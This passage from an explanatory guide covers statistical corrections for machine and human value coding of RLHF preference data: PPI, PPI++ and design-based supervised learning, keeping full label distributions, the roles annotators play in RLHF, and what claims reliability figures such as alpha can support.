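If the model finds justice in 5.3% of all responses, and in the sample it finds 5.5% while people find 3.2%, the corrected share is 5.3 − 2.3 = 3.0%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. (The formulas usually apply the model's share to the responses outside the sample, which makes little difference when the sample is small.)

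A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human sample and gives the model's codes only as much weight as they deserve:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share outside the sample − model's share in the sample)

If the model's codes are useless, the best λ is 0 and the team simply reports the human share. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. Suppose a model codes 100,000 responses with the error rates from the opening example, people code a random 2,000 of them, and the true share is 3%. The formulas then give these margins of error:

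| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human sample only | ±0.75 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±1.05 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.83 |
| PPI++ | ±0.61 |

Two of the three corrections give less precise estimates than the human sample alone, because the model's many false cases add noise. PPI++ gives a more precise estimate, which human coding alone would need about 3,000 responses to match. That saves a third of the human coding, much less than a team might expect from 98,000 extra machine codes.

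Design-based supervised learning, the method Egami and colleagues introduced, extends the idea to regressions. A team could use it to ask whether chosen responses express more autonomy after accounting for topic and length. It replaces each code with a corrected value:

corrected value = predicted code + (human code − predicted code) / probability of human coding

The second part applies only to responses that people coded. If people code a random 2% of responses and reject a predicted "autonomy" code for one of them, its corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.02 = −49. This value cancels the model's likely errors on 49 similar responses that nobody checked, though it means nothing for that response alone. In a regression over the whole dataset, these corrections remove the bias, whatever errors the model makes.

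The method works only if every response has a known chance of being selected for human coding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera warn that it fails if researchers select texts for convenience, such as the easiest or most ambiguous ones. The human codes must also be trustworthy, since the method uses them to correct for the model's errors.

With the tweets, design-based supervised learning brought every model's estimate close to the one from human labels, but the estimates were imprecise. When people had labeled 10% of the tweets, the confidence interval for the party difference was 0.25 wide using the human labels alone. Adding labels from a single language model widened it to 0.30 with the best model and 0.46 with the worst. A combination of three models did about as well as the human labels alone, so the machine labels did not improve precision for this question. Accurate machine codes can help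 more. Free software exists for both approaches, including the *dsl* package for R, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that experts typically need to code 5 to 10% of the texts. For rare values, the number of sampled responses that express the value matters more than the percentage coded. If 3% of the responses in a dataset of 5,000 express a value, a 5% sample would contain only about seven or eight of them.

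### Reporting more than one label

Corrections still assume that each response has one right answer for each value. A team that doubts this can keep the full distribution of codes. If six of ten coders choose autonomy for response B in the diagnosis comparison, three choose care and one chooses honesty, the dataset can record 60%, 30% and 10% instead of only "autonomy".

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, similarly propose that developers of preference datasets publish every annotator's choice, as the updated HelpSteer2 dataset does, because disagreement often reflects legitimate differences between people. They acknowledge that this costs more and that legitimate variation is hard to separate from error. Even ten coders per response give only a rough distribution, since a share of 60% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

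Recording only one winning response can leave out others that people also find acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot responses to 107 prompts about local issues. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three participants, who could accept as many responses as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses won majority support. In the paper's example, 1957 and 1963 are both reasonable answers to when Malaysia became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

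The 79% is weaker evidence of distinct, legitimate viewpoints than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-supported responses. Their written reasons are better evidence, since some describe a coherent local or practical view. The study still shows that picking one winner discards responses most people would accept, whatever their reasons.

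A model can also learn separate patterns for annotations that reflect different values. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group annotations by the values behind them and adjust a model's confidence for each group so that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. They tested this on HH-RLHF with the value labels from *Value Imprint*. Their model correctly predicted the response annotators preferred in 64% of cases, compared with 61% for a model that ignored values and 63% for the best alternative that used them. The value labels probably depend largely on a conversation's topic, so some of this small gain may come from knowing the topic.

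Modeling groups requires enough data for each one. In another dataset, Parappan and Henao couldn't check the model's confidence for the value of stimulation because fewer than 0.1% of annotations expressed it and all of those had the same label. Modeling groups also requires identifying which value group applies to each new comparison. Modeling individual coders avoids grouping people or their codes, but it requires many codes from each person and doesn't easily extend to new coders.

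If coders can't tell autonomy from care, a team can report a broader category that is easier to code, such as "concern for the father". But the dataset can then no longer show whether annotators preferred letting him decide or being gentle with him.

Finally, a team can decline to code a response. This is honest, but the uncoded responses won't be a random selection. If a developer trained a model to be honest using only the comparisons that every coder found clear, the model would see few cases like the diagnosis comparison, where honesty conflicts with something else and the model may most need guidance.

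### What are the annotators for?

Which treatment is right depends partly on why people's judgments matter in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that preference annotators can have:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for.
- **Evidence:** annotators help the designers find something out, either a fact, such as whether a medical dose is correct, or what a community thinks.
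- **Authority:** annotators represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, the designers can reasonably compare annotators' answers with their own and remove those who often differ. Agreement is also a reasonable test when annotators give evidence about facts. But if annotators are supposed to show what a community thinks, their disagreement may be what the designers need to know, and a majority vote would hide it. If annotators have the authority to decide, removing them for disagreeing would be like expelling legislators for how they vote. A majority vote can still settle the matter in this case, because people often accept it as fair even when they disagree with the result.

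Developers have used annotators in more than one of these roles. OpenAI screened InstructGPT annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, which Coyne classes as extension. Anthropic's HH-RLHF team mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", which Coyne classes as evidence. An auditor of HH-RLHF therefore shouldn't treat an unusual preference as a mistake just because the designers would have chosen differently.

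Coyne doesn't discuss value coders, but the same roles can apply to them. Coders who apply a team's codebook extend the team's judgment, so if the codebook settles a case, it is appropriate to assign a single code and test whether coders agree. If the team wants to know how ordinary readers would understand response B, it needs a representative group of readers and should report the distribution of their answers. A hospital could also give a panel of patients the authority to decide what should count as respecting autonomy in a medical chatbot. Their decision could then go into the codebook, even if no fact had settled the question before.

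One project can involve two of these roles. In *Value Imprint*, the coders applied a codebook to choices that crowdworkers had made by their own standards.

Coyne recommends choosing the role separately for each kind of judgment. For example, a company might use extension for the chatbot's tone and authority for politically controversial questions. This would be expensive, because each kind of judgment might need different annotators, instructions and checks. It would also leave open how to weigh the different kinds of judgment when they conflict, although Coyne points out that any system with a single reward already requires that choice, if only implicitly.

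### Which claims can the codes support?

Moderate reliability can be enough for a rough claim about a common value. Suppose 68% of responses are about information, and coders detect 90% of these and correctly leave out 85% of the others. Alpha would be only about 0.55, but the observed share would be 66%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the coders correctly left out 99% of the others, alpha would rise to 0.73 but the observed share would fall to 62%. Either set of codes can support the claim that most responses are about information, but the team needs a random sample with trusted codes to give an exact percentage.

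A rare value needs its own reliability test. Two coders with the error rates from the opening example would have an alpha of 0.34 for justice, and more than half of their justice codes would be wrong. If they detected 90% of the real cases of justice and wrongly marked only 0.3% of the other examples, alpha would be 0.81 and about 90% of their justice codes would be right. A team could then report the share with reasonable confidence and use most of the examples coded as justice.

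A high alpha is not enough to establish a difference between datasets, because the coders may share a bias that affects one dataset more than the other. The same coders should use the same codebook without knowing which dataset a response comes from, and the team should estimate error rates for each dataset. Small differences are especially suspect. In *Value Imprint*, the share of texts that the classifier coded as Wisdom/Knowledge was 0.13 percentage points higher for chosen texts than for rejected ones. Wrongly assigning that code to an additional 0.2% of the chosen texts that don't express the value would be enough to produce this gap.

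Claims about single responses are the hardest to support, because alpha describes a set of codes, not any single code. If one coder with the original error rates marks a response as justice, the code has a 45% chance of being correct. If a second coder independently marks it too, the chance rises to 96%, but requiring both codes would miss 36% of the responses that do express justice. If the second coder makes all the same mistakes as the first, the chance stays at 45%.
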